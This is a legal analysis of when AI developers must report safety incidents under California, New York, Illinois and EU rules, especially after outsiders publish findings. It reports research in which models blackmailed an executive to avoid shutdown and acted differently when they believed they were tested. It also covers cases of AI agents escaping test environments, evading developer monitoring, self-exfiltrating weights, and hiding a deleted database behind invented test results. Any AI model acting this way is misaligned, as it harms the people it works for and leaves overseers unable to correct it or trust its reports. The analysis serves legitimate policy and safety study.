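# When published research makes an AI developer aware of a reportable incident

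## How incident-reporting deadlines depend on what a developer knows

Laws in the European Union and California require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report certain dangerous incidents to a public authority within a set time. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. When that time starts generally depends on what the company knows about the incident, which it may learn from outsiders. Suppose a university group posts a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) reporting that a model already on sale evaded its developer's monitoring while doing ordinary work for a customer. Whether a deadline has begun may depend on whether someone at the developer read the paper closely, an engineer there scrolled past a thread about it, or nobody there saw it at all.

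A developer could plausibly first learn of an incident from published research. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance institute GovAI, lists how the public learned of recent incidents: independent research, disclosures by AI firms, disclosures by companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. Its author, Zaheed Kara, takes this as a sign of gaps in the reporting rules. That may be right, but the list covers only how the public found out. The legal deadline depends on when the developer knew, which may well have been earlier.

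### Event, trigger and deadline

A reporting duty has three parts: a qualifying event, a knowledge trigger and a deadline. The qualifying event is what the company must report, which is a "critical safety incident" under the three state laws and a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act. A paper can easily be alarming without describing either. The knowledge trigger is the state of knowledge that starts the reporting clock, which is the period from the trigger to the filing deadline.

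A deadline counted from the incident can expire before the developer knows there is anything to report, although it would be easier to check than one counted from discovery. If thieves copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) in January and the developer finds the traces in June, a 15-day deadline counted from the theft will have expired months earlier. The developer would already be in breach when it found out, which would give it a fairly good reason not to report the theft.

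Cybersecurity law handles the problem the same way. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, manufacturers of digital products must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. The final report on a vulnerability is instead due 14 days after a fix is available, which the manufacturer will probably know about.

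When a reporting deadline runs from the date a company learns of an incident, a company that looks less carefully can end up with a later deadline. The evidence of what the company knew, and when, is also in its own emails, tickets and logs. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises staff to record when the relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they made the reporting decision. This record protects a careful company, and it is also the first thing an attorney general would ask for. A publication helps establish the timing because it has a public date, and the company cannot have learned anything from it before then.

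The purpose of these laws weighs against interpreting them in a way that rewards inattention. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, describes the law as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, with government bodies able to verify companies' claims. A developer that avoided reading about its own models would frustrate that aim. However, a law's purpose only helps to choose between interpretations that its wording allows.

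### What exactly the developer knows

"The developer knew" can mean that it knew the paper existed, that the behaviour in the paper had really occurred, or that the behaviour met the legal definition of a reportable incident. People confuse these meanings, but whether a report is late can depend on which one applies.

Suppose the preprint in the example appears on March 1, 2027, and a safety researcher at the developer reads it on March 3. At that point the company has only an outside claim, which could be wrong if, for example, the group tested an old version or a customer's own software caused the failure. Engineers check the logs and confirm the behaviour on March 10. On March 20, the company's lawyers conclude that the incident meets the statutory definition.

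California allows 15 days, so the report is due on March 18, March 25 or April 4, depending on which of those three moments the period is counted from. New York allows 72 hours, which makes the deadline March 6, March 13 or March 23. A California report filed on March 22 would be four days late counting from the first moment and three days early counting from the second.

The last of these matters because applying the legal label takes some judgement, even though someone who knows the facts cannot normally plead ignorance of the label. Part of the state definition covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two competent people could disagree about whether a given episode does. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that it can be unclear whether an incident is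 reportable even when the facts are agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had done it. GovAI notes that California officials nevertheless said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

### Actual, constructive and imputed knowledge

Lawyers have an older vocabulary for what a person or company knows, and arguments about these triggers will borrow from it.

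*Actual knowledge* is what a person or company in fact knows. For example, a developer has actual knowledge of an incident when its head of safety reads a preprint about it, checks the logs and sees that it happened.

A company has *constructive knowledge* of a fact when the law treats the company as knowing it because reasonable care would have revealed it. For example, a developer may have constructive knowledge of an incident if researchers send their paper and the supporting logs to its published security address and nobody opens the mailbox for a month.

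*Inquiry notice* is knowledge of facts suspicious enough that a reasonable person would investigate. For example, an engineer sees a thread with timestamps and screenshots that appear to show the company's model inside a stranger's server.

*Imputation* is the rule that treats a company as knowing what its employees and agents know. If a member of the developer's incident team reads a preprint about a reportable incident, believes it and tells no one, the rule still treats the developer as knowing about the incident.

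Constructive knowledge and inquiry notice overlap, and their relationship varies between bodies of law. Under section 19 of California's Civil Code, a person who has actual notice of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire also has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry might have revealed. That section is a general provision about "notice", whereas the state's AI law uses the word "discovering", so whether section 19 applies to the AI law is open to argument. Under a looser approach, inquiry notice only requires the company to start investigating, and the company is treated as having knowledge later, when a diligent investigation would have found the answer.

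Imputation also has limits. The usual American rule, set out in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, imputes to the company facts that are material to the employee's duties. The rule is easy to apply to an incident responder who reads the thread, but much harder to apply to a recruiter who sees it at home on a Sunday. If an employee knows only that a paper makes a claim, the company learns only that through her. Its knowledge that the claim is true would have to be established another way, such as by an investigation or a rule of constructive knowledge.

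### Whom the laws bind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose "foundation model" with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the incident-reporting duty as applying to all frontier developers, but the civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation in an action by the Attorney General, as applying only to large ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

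Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Section 22757.13, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires the office to give the public a way to report, so researchers who post a preprint could file a report themselves. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Developers are not on that list, so filing a report with the state does not by itself notify the developer. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot conclude that a company failed to file just because it has said nothing publicly.

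New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The final version uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. California's law does not expressly include the geographic limit or the university exemption, and it may reach developers outside the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

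In New York, developers report incidents to DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Its registration portal is already open, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version of the law. Here too, the duty to report incidents falls on every frontier developer, though National Law Review describes the penalties as applying to large ones. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the text of the duty, which includes a channel for the public much like California's. DIGIT can also write regulations, which may settle some of the doubts about the statute without a court ruling.

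Illinois follows at the same time with SB 315. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes SB 315's requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent compliance audits.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The deadlines in days are in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice rather than in Article 55. The Code is a voluntary document that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that have not signed are still bound by Article 55, but may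 demonstrate compliance by other means.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European duties began on August 2, 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, and providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance. A paper about an older model can therefore fall within a transitional period that doesn't apply to the model's successor. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. For the largest developers, that maximum is far more than either state can seek for a single violation.

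### Whether federal law displaces the state rules

As of early December 2026, no comprehensive federal law overrides state AI regulation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation, with pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) still under debate.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation impliedly overrides some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports both steps and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's reply that neither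 the president nor the Commission has that power. On present evidence, a developer would be unwise to treat either step as suspending a state reporting deadline.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a floor, so more protective state laws would survive, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet out. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. If the federal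 rules became a floor, comparing the lengths of deadlines would not be enough to show which law protects the public more, because a 72-hour deadline that starts late can end after a 15-day deadline that starts early.

In both states, the reporting office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply through that document, though it would still have to send New York copies of its reports. The federal document's wording would determine what triggers the developer's duty to report.

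California's law may also change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor their own models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. The proposal does not address what outsiders publish about those models. On November 18 the state released broad recommendations for further AI safety legislation, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

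The deadlines and the words that start them are as follows.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, danger to life | 24 hours | the developer "discovers" that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as law enforcement |
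| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 72 hours | "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, danger to life | 24 hours | the developer "discovers" that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as law enforcement |
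| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "without undue delay" | no separate trigger words | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (2 for critical infrastructure) | the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

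## When a published finding describes a reportable incident

A published paper starts a developer's deadline for reporting only if it describes a qualifying event. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, the state's reporting channel must collect the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that has only read about a worrying test score could not provide either.

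The definitions of a reportable incident are narrower than most readers would guess. They also differ enough between the American states and the EU that an incident described in a paper can be reportable in the EU but not in California.

### Three categories that require harm

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Section 1420 of New York's General Business Law repeats them almost word for word, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois defines the term identically. A paper that describes a critical safety incident under one state's law should therefore describe one under the other two, unless their courts or regulators interpret the definition differently.

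Three of the four categories require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal), that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury

One injured person is enough in the cases of weights and loss of control, though the law does not define "loss of control". The bar for catastrophic risk is far higher. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

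- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that was already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

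On the natural reading, a risk of that size materialises only when the harm reaches that size, so a $40 million cyberattack by an unsupervised model would not qualify. A lawyer could argue that the word "harm" has no minimum and that any harm from such a risk is enough. But the thresholds would then have very little effect, and Arnold and Llerena read them as applying to the harm that actually occurs. They add that a law covering only damage on this scale would give the government little information it did not already have. For the same reason, a developer is unlikely to first learn of such an event from a preprint.

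### Deception of the developer

The fourth category is the one a research paper is most likely to describe, because it requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place, but only if the model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

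The law does not define deceptive techniques. An agent that ignores a restriction and then edits the log has both disobeyed and deceived, but one that ignores it openly may only have disobeyed. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to establish if it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and that the same conduct can look like a model using every available means to finish its task. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". That definition doesn't bind an American court, but it would be easier to apply because it is based on the model's effect on other people. However, "systematically" might rule out a single lie.

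The deception must also be directed at the developer. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database and invents test results to hide the loss. It has deceived the customer, and the incident may be expensive, but the agent hasn't interfered with the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests so that the developer's misuse filter lets them through comes much closer to the statutory category. Outsiders can rarely see a developer's monitoring, so a paper will often show the deceptive conduct but leave open whether it fooled the developer. Answering that question requires the developer's logs.

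It is unclear whether the attempt has to succeed. The phrase "to subvert" describes an aim, which suggests that a failed attempt can count. If only successful deception counted, the duty would apply mainly where the developer's monitoring had missed the event, which would be an odd result.

The exclusion for evaluations probably covers outsiders' tests as well as the developer's own. The clause refers to "an evaluation" without saying who must run it, although the same sentence mentions the frontier developer twice. The exclusion is probably meant to avoid requiring a report every time a tester provokes the behaviour, and that reason applies equally to tests run by a university. However, California's act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which is a reason to read an exclusion narrowly. Even so, it would be hard for a court to limit "an evaluation" to the developer's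 own evaluations on that basis alone.

More importantly, the exclusion applies only if the evaluation is designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. If researchers are measuring coding skill and the model unexpectedly tampers with its developer's monitoring, the exclusion does not apply. Arnold and Llerena make a similar argument about the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

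They consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They argue that added capability cannot be enough by itself, because most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the risk somewhat. They also think that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from the mass harm in the definition. The second argument seems weaker, because this is the only category that does not require harm. If the absence of harm weighed heavily against reporting, the category would add little to the other three.

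It seems better to judge by what the behaviour reveals about the model. The definition includes evading the developer's control as one of its three routes to catastrophe. A model that has learned to hide its work from its developer is therefore a strong candidate for reporting if it can carry out serious cyberattacks, but a weak one if it has no dangerous capabilities. The legislative findings in California's act and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* support this approach, since both describe reporting as a way for the government to monitor advanced capabilities that may threaten the public.

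"Increased" also needs a baseline, and the statute does not supply one. A natural choice is the developer's latest risk assessment, which large developers must summarise publicly when they release a model. But a developer whose assessment already assumed that the model might evade monitoring could then say that the incident had not increased the risk.

### Serious incidents and near misses in the EU

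The EU definition depends on the outcome. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
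- serious harm to property or the environment

The words "leads to" mean that one of these outcomes must have occurred. The European Commission explained the definition in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025. The draft concerns high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment tools, and expressly does not cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models. But the same definition applies to those models, so the draft is useful evidence of how the Commission reads it.

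Under the draft's test, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and misdiagnoses the patient, and the patient suffers. The draft limits this to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

Fundamental rights are a partial exception to the harm requirement, because the outcome is a breach of a legal obligation and nobody has to show an injury. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, so an infringement would be reportable only if it significantly interferes with EU Charter rights on a large scale, for example when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

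The American and European definitions therefore overlap, but each covers incidents the other does not. A single death from bad medical advice can be a serious incident in the EU, but in California it would qualify only if it also involved a loss of control or one of the other categories. A model's deception of its developer that harms nobody might be a critical safety incident in California, but Article 3(49) has no equivalent category.

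In the EU, an episode of that kind may instead be a near miss, which the Code of Practice defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If an agent sends destructive commands to a real power station and an engineer cuts its connection in time, no serious incident has occurred under Article 3(49). The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, but signatories must still consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. They may also have to update the Model Report, the safety documentation they give the AI Office, after a near miss.

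### Cyberattacks and stolen weights under the Code

Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Exfiltration here means that an unauthorised person, or the model itself, has accessed the weights or transferred them from secure storage. But Article 3(49) mentions neither cybersecurity breaches nor weights, so it is unclear whether a signatory must report a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

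On one reading, the timetable only sets how quickly a developer must report events that already qualify for reporting. The commitment is to report "serious incidents", and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A cyberattack that seriously damaged property would have a 15-day deadline as property damage, which the cybersecurity line would shorten to five days.

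The other reading is that signatories have promised to report serious breaches whether or not further harm follows. Self-exfiltration rarely causes injury or damage at the moment it happens, so including it in the timetable would achieve little if only breaches that led to further harm were reportable. The recitals also call for a purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk, and a voluntary code can go further than the statute behind it.

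The Commission's draft guidance offers limited support for treating the theft itself as serious harm to property, which might reconcile the two. Under the draft, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, but copied weights still work for their owner. The draft also treats a reduction in value as relevant but not decisive. However, it lists economic impact and effects on related operations among the factors, and it was not written with model weights in mind.

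The narrower reading probably better describes what Article 55 requires, because the glossary deals directly with conflicts between the Code and the Act. A signatory would still take a risk by ignoring an event that the timetable lists. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a signatory has fairly little to lose by filing. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form that the Commission issued on November 4, 2025, for reports under Article 55. A common form makes filing easier in doubtful cases, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the Code and the Act.

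### Four kinds of publication

Most publications about a model's dangerous behaviour fall into one of four kinds. The table shows how each fares under the two definitions.

| What the publication describes | Critical safety incident (state laws) | Serious incident (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited behaviour in a simulation | No | No, and probably not a near miss |
| A test with effects on real third parties | Usually not, unless the model also deceived its developer | Yes, if a listed harm resulted; otherwise possibly a near miss |
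| Harm in actual use | Only if it involves mass harm, injury from loss of control, or another listed category | Yes, if the harm is serious or the infringement of rights is large enough |
| Stolen weights | Only if someone is injured, or the model deceived its developer to remove them | Disputed unless a listed harm resulted |

### Elicited behaviour in a simulation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues published in June 2025, is an example of a finding that is alarming but not reportable. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic and competitors including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company and could send messages on its own. It learned from the inbox that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers had arranged the situation so that the model had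 few obvious options besides blackmail and accepting the shutdown.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models at least sometimes cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive trapped in a server room.

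The reporting duties discussed here were not yet in force in June 2025, but if Anthropic published the same study today, it still would not trigger a reporting deadline. The executive did not exist, so there was no death, injury or infringement of anyone's rights. The state laws' fourth category would not apply either, because blackmail is a threat and need not involve deception, the target was an executive at a customer rather than the model's developer, and the researchers had designed the scenario to elicit harmful behaviour. The study also does not look like a near miss in the EU, since emails to fictional people could not have caused a serious incident.

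One of the study's results weakens the assumption that simulations exaggerate. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated it was being tested. Tests may therefore understate how often a model would behave this way in real use, although a model's statements about its situation are uncertain evidence of what drives its behaviour. Even so, the result is evidence of a tendency, and both definitions require an event. Lynch and colleagues reported that they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

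Such a study can still lead a developer to an incident. If engineers at OpenAI read about the blackmail, searched their own records and found a real case, that case might be reportable. California's act requires each developer to report incidents involving its own frontier models, so any duty to report would be OpenAI's, and Anthropic would not have to report what it had found about a competitor's model.

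### Tests with effects on real third parties

Some tests affect systems outside the test environment. For example, a university group might give a released model a set of hacking exercises on an isolated network, and the model might find a way onto the internet and break into a real company's server to look for the answers. Unlike the blackmail study, the group's paper about this test would describe an incident with a real victim.

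The finding still may not describe a critical safety incident. The harm categories don't apply without an injury or damage on an enormous scale. The evaluation exclusion doesn't help the developer much, because the group was testing hacking ability, not deception. But the fourth category concerns the developer's controls, and the model escaped from the university's network. The developer would need to find that the model also deceived the developer's own monitoring, for example by disguising the attack as part of an exercise.

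This distinguishes the university's case from the Hugging Face intrusion, where the models broke out of an environment that OpenAI itself had built. California did not consider even that incident reportable, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes the result as a gap in the law.

Under Article 3(49), the outcome depends on what the intruder did to the server. Permanently destroying the company's data could be serious harm to property, but only reading a few files probably would not be. If the files contained many people's personal data, the developer would also have to consider whether the incident broke EU data protection law on a large enough scale to meet the Commission's narrow test. If the Code's broader reading is right, a signatory might have to report a serious breach within five days even if no other harm followed.

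### Harm in actual use

A paper can also document harm to a model's ordinary users. Doctors might describe a patient who died after a chatbot built on a released model recommended the wrong dose. The EU definition fits this case well because a person has died, the definition allows an indirect causal link, and relying on a medical chatbot is at least foreseeable. The paper would still need to show that the patient would probably have lived without the advice.

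In the three states, the same death would be reportable only if it came from a loss of control. That phrase is undefined, but a wrong answer to a medical question does not normally suggest that anyone has lost control of the model. A security company's report on criminals who used a model for extortion would not usually describe a reportable incident either. If the criminals were directing the attack, the model was acting under human supervision, and few such attacks cause a billion dollars of damage.

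Many studies of actual use report patterns rather than individual cases. Researchers might find, for instance, that recruitment tools built on one model rejected women more often than men across 20,000 applications. Such a pattern has no single date, but the Code of Practice lets signatories approximate an incident's start and end dates and asks them to identify "the victim or affected group", which suggests that a pattern can be an incident. It is harder to determine whether the disparity infringes EU equality law. A statistical paper may not settle this, because it can depend on how employers used the tools and whether they had a legal justification.

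### Evidence of stolen weights

Outsiders may notice a theft of model weights before the developer does. A researcher might find the weights on a file-sharing site, or show that an unknown company's service is running a copy of the model. That news would be urgent, but under the state laws the theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the earlier example of a January theft, California's 15 days could not start before an injury occurred. If the injury came in September, knowing about the theft in June would not start the 15 days.

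California's legislature seems to have chosen this limit deliberately. The same act adds whistleblower protections to the Labor Code, and their separate definition of critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". The definition that governs reporting omits those words. A court would find it difficult to read them in, even though it is instructed to construe the act liberally. Arnold and Llerena recommend that lawmakers make model theft reportable even when no harm has followed.

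Whether the event is reportable can depend on how the weights were removed. If the model copied out its own weights and used deception to get past the developer's monitoring, the event could fall within the fourth category even if no one was injured. Theft of the same file by a person would not fall within that category. In the EU, both cases meet the Code's definition of exfiltration, and the answer for both depends on whether the Code's timetable extends beyond Article 3(49).

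The evidence may also be ambiguous. Two models can give very similar answers because one is a copy of the other, or because someone trained one on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation may break the developer's terms of service, but it does not require access to the weights. A paper that shows only that two models' outputs are similar therefore does not establish whether anyone stole the weights.

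## California: what counts as "discovering" an incident

Both of California's deadlines for critical safety incidents start at discovery. Under section 22757.13(c) of the Business and Professions Code, a developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, and 24 hours to give an urgent warning once it "discovers" an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

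Section 22757.11 defines twelve terms used in the act, but "discover" is not one of them. As of May 2026, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, had not defined it either. Its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a filing portal and otherwise refers developers to the text of the bill. The act expressly lets the office adopt regulations only to designate equivalent federal rules, so a binding definition would probably have to come from a court or the Legislature.

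No court appears to have interpreted "discovering" yet. In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging in part that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping their test environment. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition, and doesn't mention a claim for late reporting. The case may therefore end without a ruling on what "discovering" means.

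There are three plausible readings. A developer discovers an incident when:

- it has concluded that a critical safety incident occurred (the conclusion reading)
- it knows the facts that make the event a critical safety incident, whatever it thinks about the legal label (the facts reading)
- it should have known those facts (the constructive-knowledge reading)

The readings give different answers in the earlier example, where a safety researcher at the developer reads the preprint on March 3, 2027, and engineers confirm the behaviour a week later.

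### The conclusion reading

The argument for this reading is that a developer has to discover "the critical safety incident". That is a legally defined term, and one part of the definition (materially increased catastrophic risk) requires judgement. The report must also give the reasons the incident qualifies, which a developer cannot do before forming a view. On this argument, a developer that is still undecided has discovered an event but not yet a critical safety incident.

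A developer can discover an incident without classifying it. A shopkeeper who finds her lock broken and her till empty has discovered a burglary, even if she doesn't know how the Penal Code defines one. The developer must explain why the incident qualifies when it files its report, and it has 15 days to work that out.

The act's treatment of honest mistakes also counts against this reading. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exemption for late reports. Lawmakers could have added one if they had wanted an honest mistake about the definition to postpone the deadline.

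The bill's history also supports this reading, though more weakly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, shows that the 15 days already ran from "discovering" the incident. At that stage, unauthorised access to model weights counted even if it caused no injury, and the deception category did not require increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers therefore chose "discovering" when a developer could usually identify an incident from the facts alone. They kept the word after narrowing the definition, and nothing suggests that they meant to add time for a legal assessment.

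In the example, this reading gives the latest deadline, April 4, because the lawyers do not decide until March 20. If they never decided, the report would never be due. That seems a serious objection, because the developer would control its own deadline.

### The facts reading

To discover something ordinarily means to find out that it is so. Here, the thing discovered is an event, and the definition of an incident determines which facts about the event matter. The reporting clock therefore starts when the developer knows those facts, whether or not it thinks the event legally counts as an incident.

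The strongest support comes from the same subsection, which lets a developer file an amended report if it "discovers information about a critical safety incident" after its first one. "Discovers" has to mean actually learning something there, because a developer can't amend a report with information it merely should have had. Courts generally presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a provision. The act's whistleblower section also refers to employees with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" a problem, which fits the idea that investigation leads to discovery. But that phrase comes from an older employment statute, so it is only slight evidence of what lawmakers meant here.

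On this reading, the unchecked paper does not start the reporting period, because the company cannot discover an incident that never happened and cannot yet tell whether this one did. The period starts when the engineers confirm the behaviour on March 10, and the report is due on March 25.

The answer could be different if the company already held part of the evidence. Suppose its incident team had logged an unexplained gap in the agent's monitoring on February 20, and the transcripts in the preprint match that gap to the minute. Reading the paper might then count as discovering the incident. The act doesn't specify how certain a developer must be, but requiring complete certainty would be unworkable, because investigators seldom reach it.

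The facts reading has a weakness, because a developer that never opens the logs may never learn the facts. A court could address the worst cases by treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge, as the US Supreme Court did in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The company in that case believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That approach would apply to a manager who told engineers not to check the logs, but not to a team that was busy and forgot.

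### The constructive-knowledge reading

This reading closes the gap, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing public authorities promptly about emerging risks.
2. A deadline that depends on actual knowledge rewards developers for not checking.
3. When California courts apply time limits for lawsuits, they commonly treat a person as having discovered what a reasonable investigation would have revealed.
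4. The Legislature knew of that case law and used "discovering" in the same sense.

The first two premises are sound, and the third is accurate within its field. The fourth is doubtful. The Legislature generally said so when it wanted something less than knowledge to be enough. For example, the whistleblower section protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a serious danger, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers a "foreseeable" risk. The reporting duty contains no comparable wording.

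The act also requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. A court could therefore decide that constructive knowledge doesn't count as discovery, and some developers that fail to look for incidents could still be penalized. Engadget reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to require monitoring for potential serious incidents. OpenAI seems to assume that the current duty is limited, but a company's lobbying is poor evidence of what a statute means.

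Under this reading, the 15 days for the unchecked preprint would run from March 3 if inquiry notice is enough, or from about March 10 if the clock starts only when a reasonable investigation would have found the answer. Either way, waiting until June to open the logs would not postpone the developer's deadline.

| Reading | Report due if engineers confirm on March 10 and lawyers decide on March 20 | Report due if the developer reads the paper on March 3 and never checks |
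|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | April 4 | Never |
| Facts | March 25 | Never, unless a court treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge |
| Constructive knowledge | March 18 or March 25 | March 18 or about March 25 |

### The vetoed bill, SB 1047

Other legislation with similar triggers helps to choose between the readings. The closest example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General, counted from either learning of the incident or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. New York later adopted the quoted phrase about reasonable belief.

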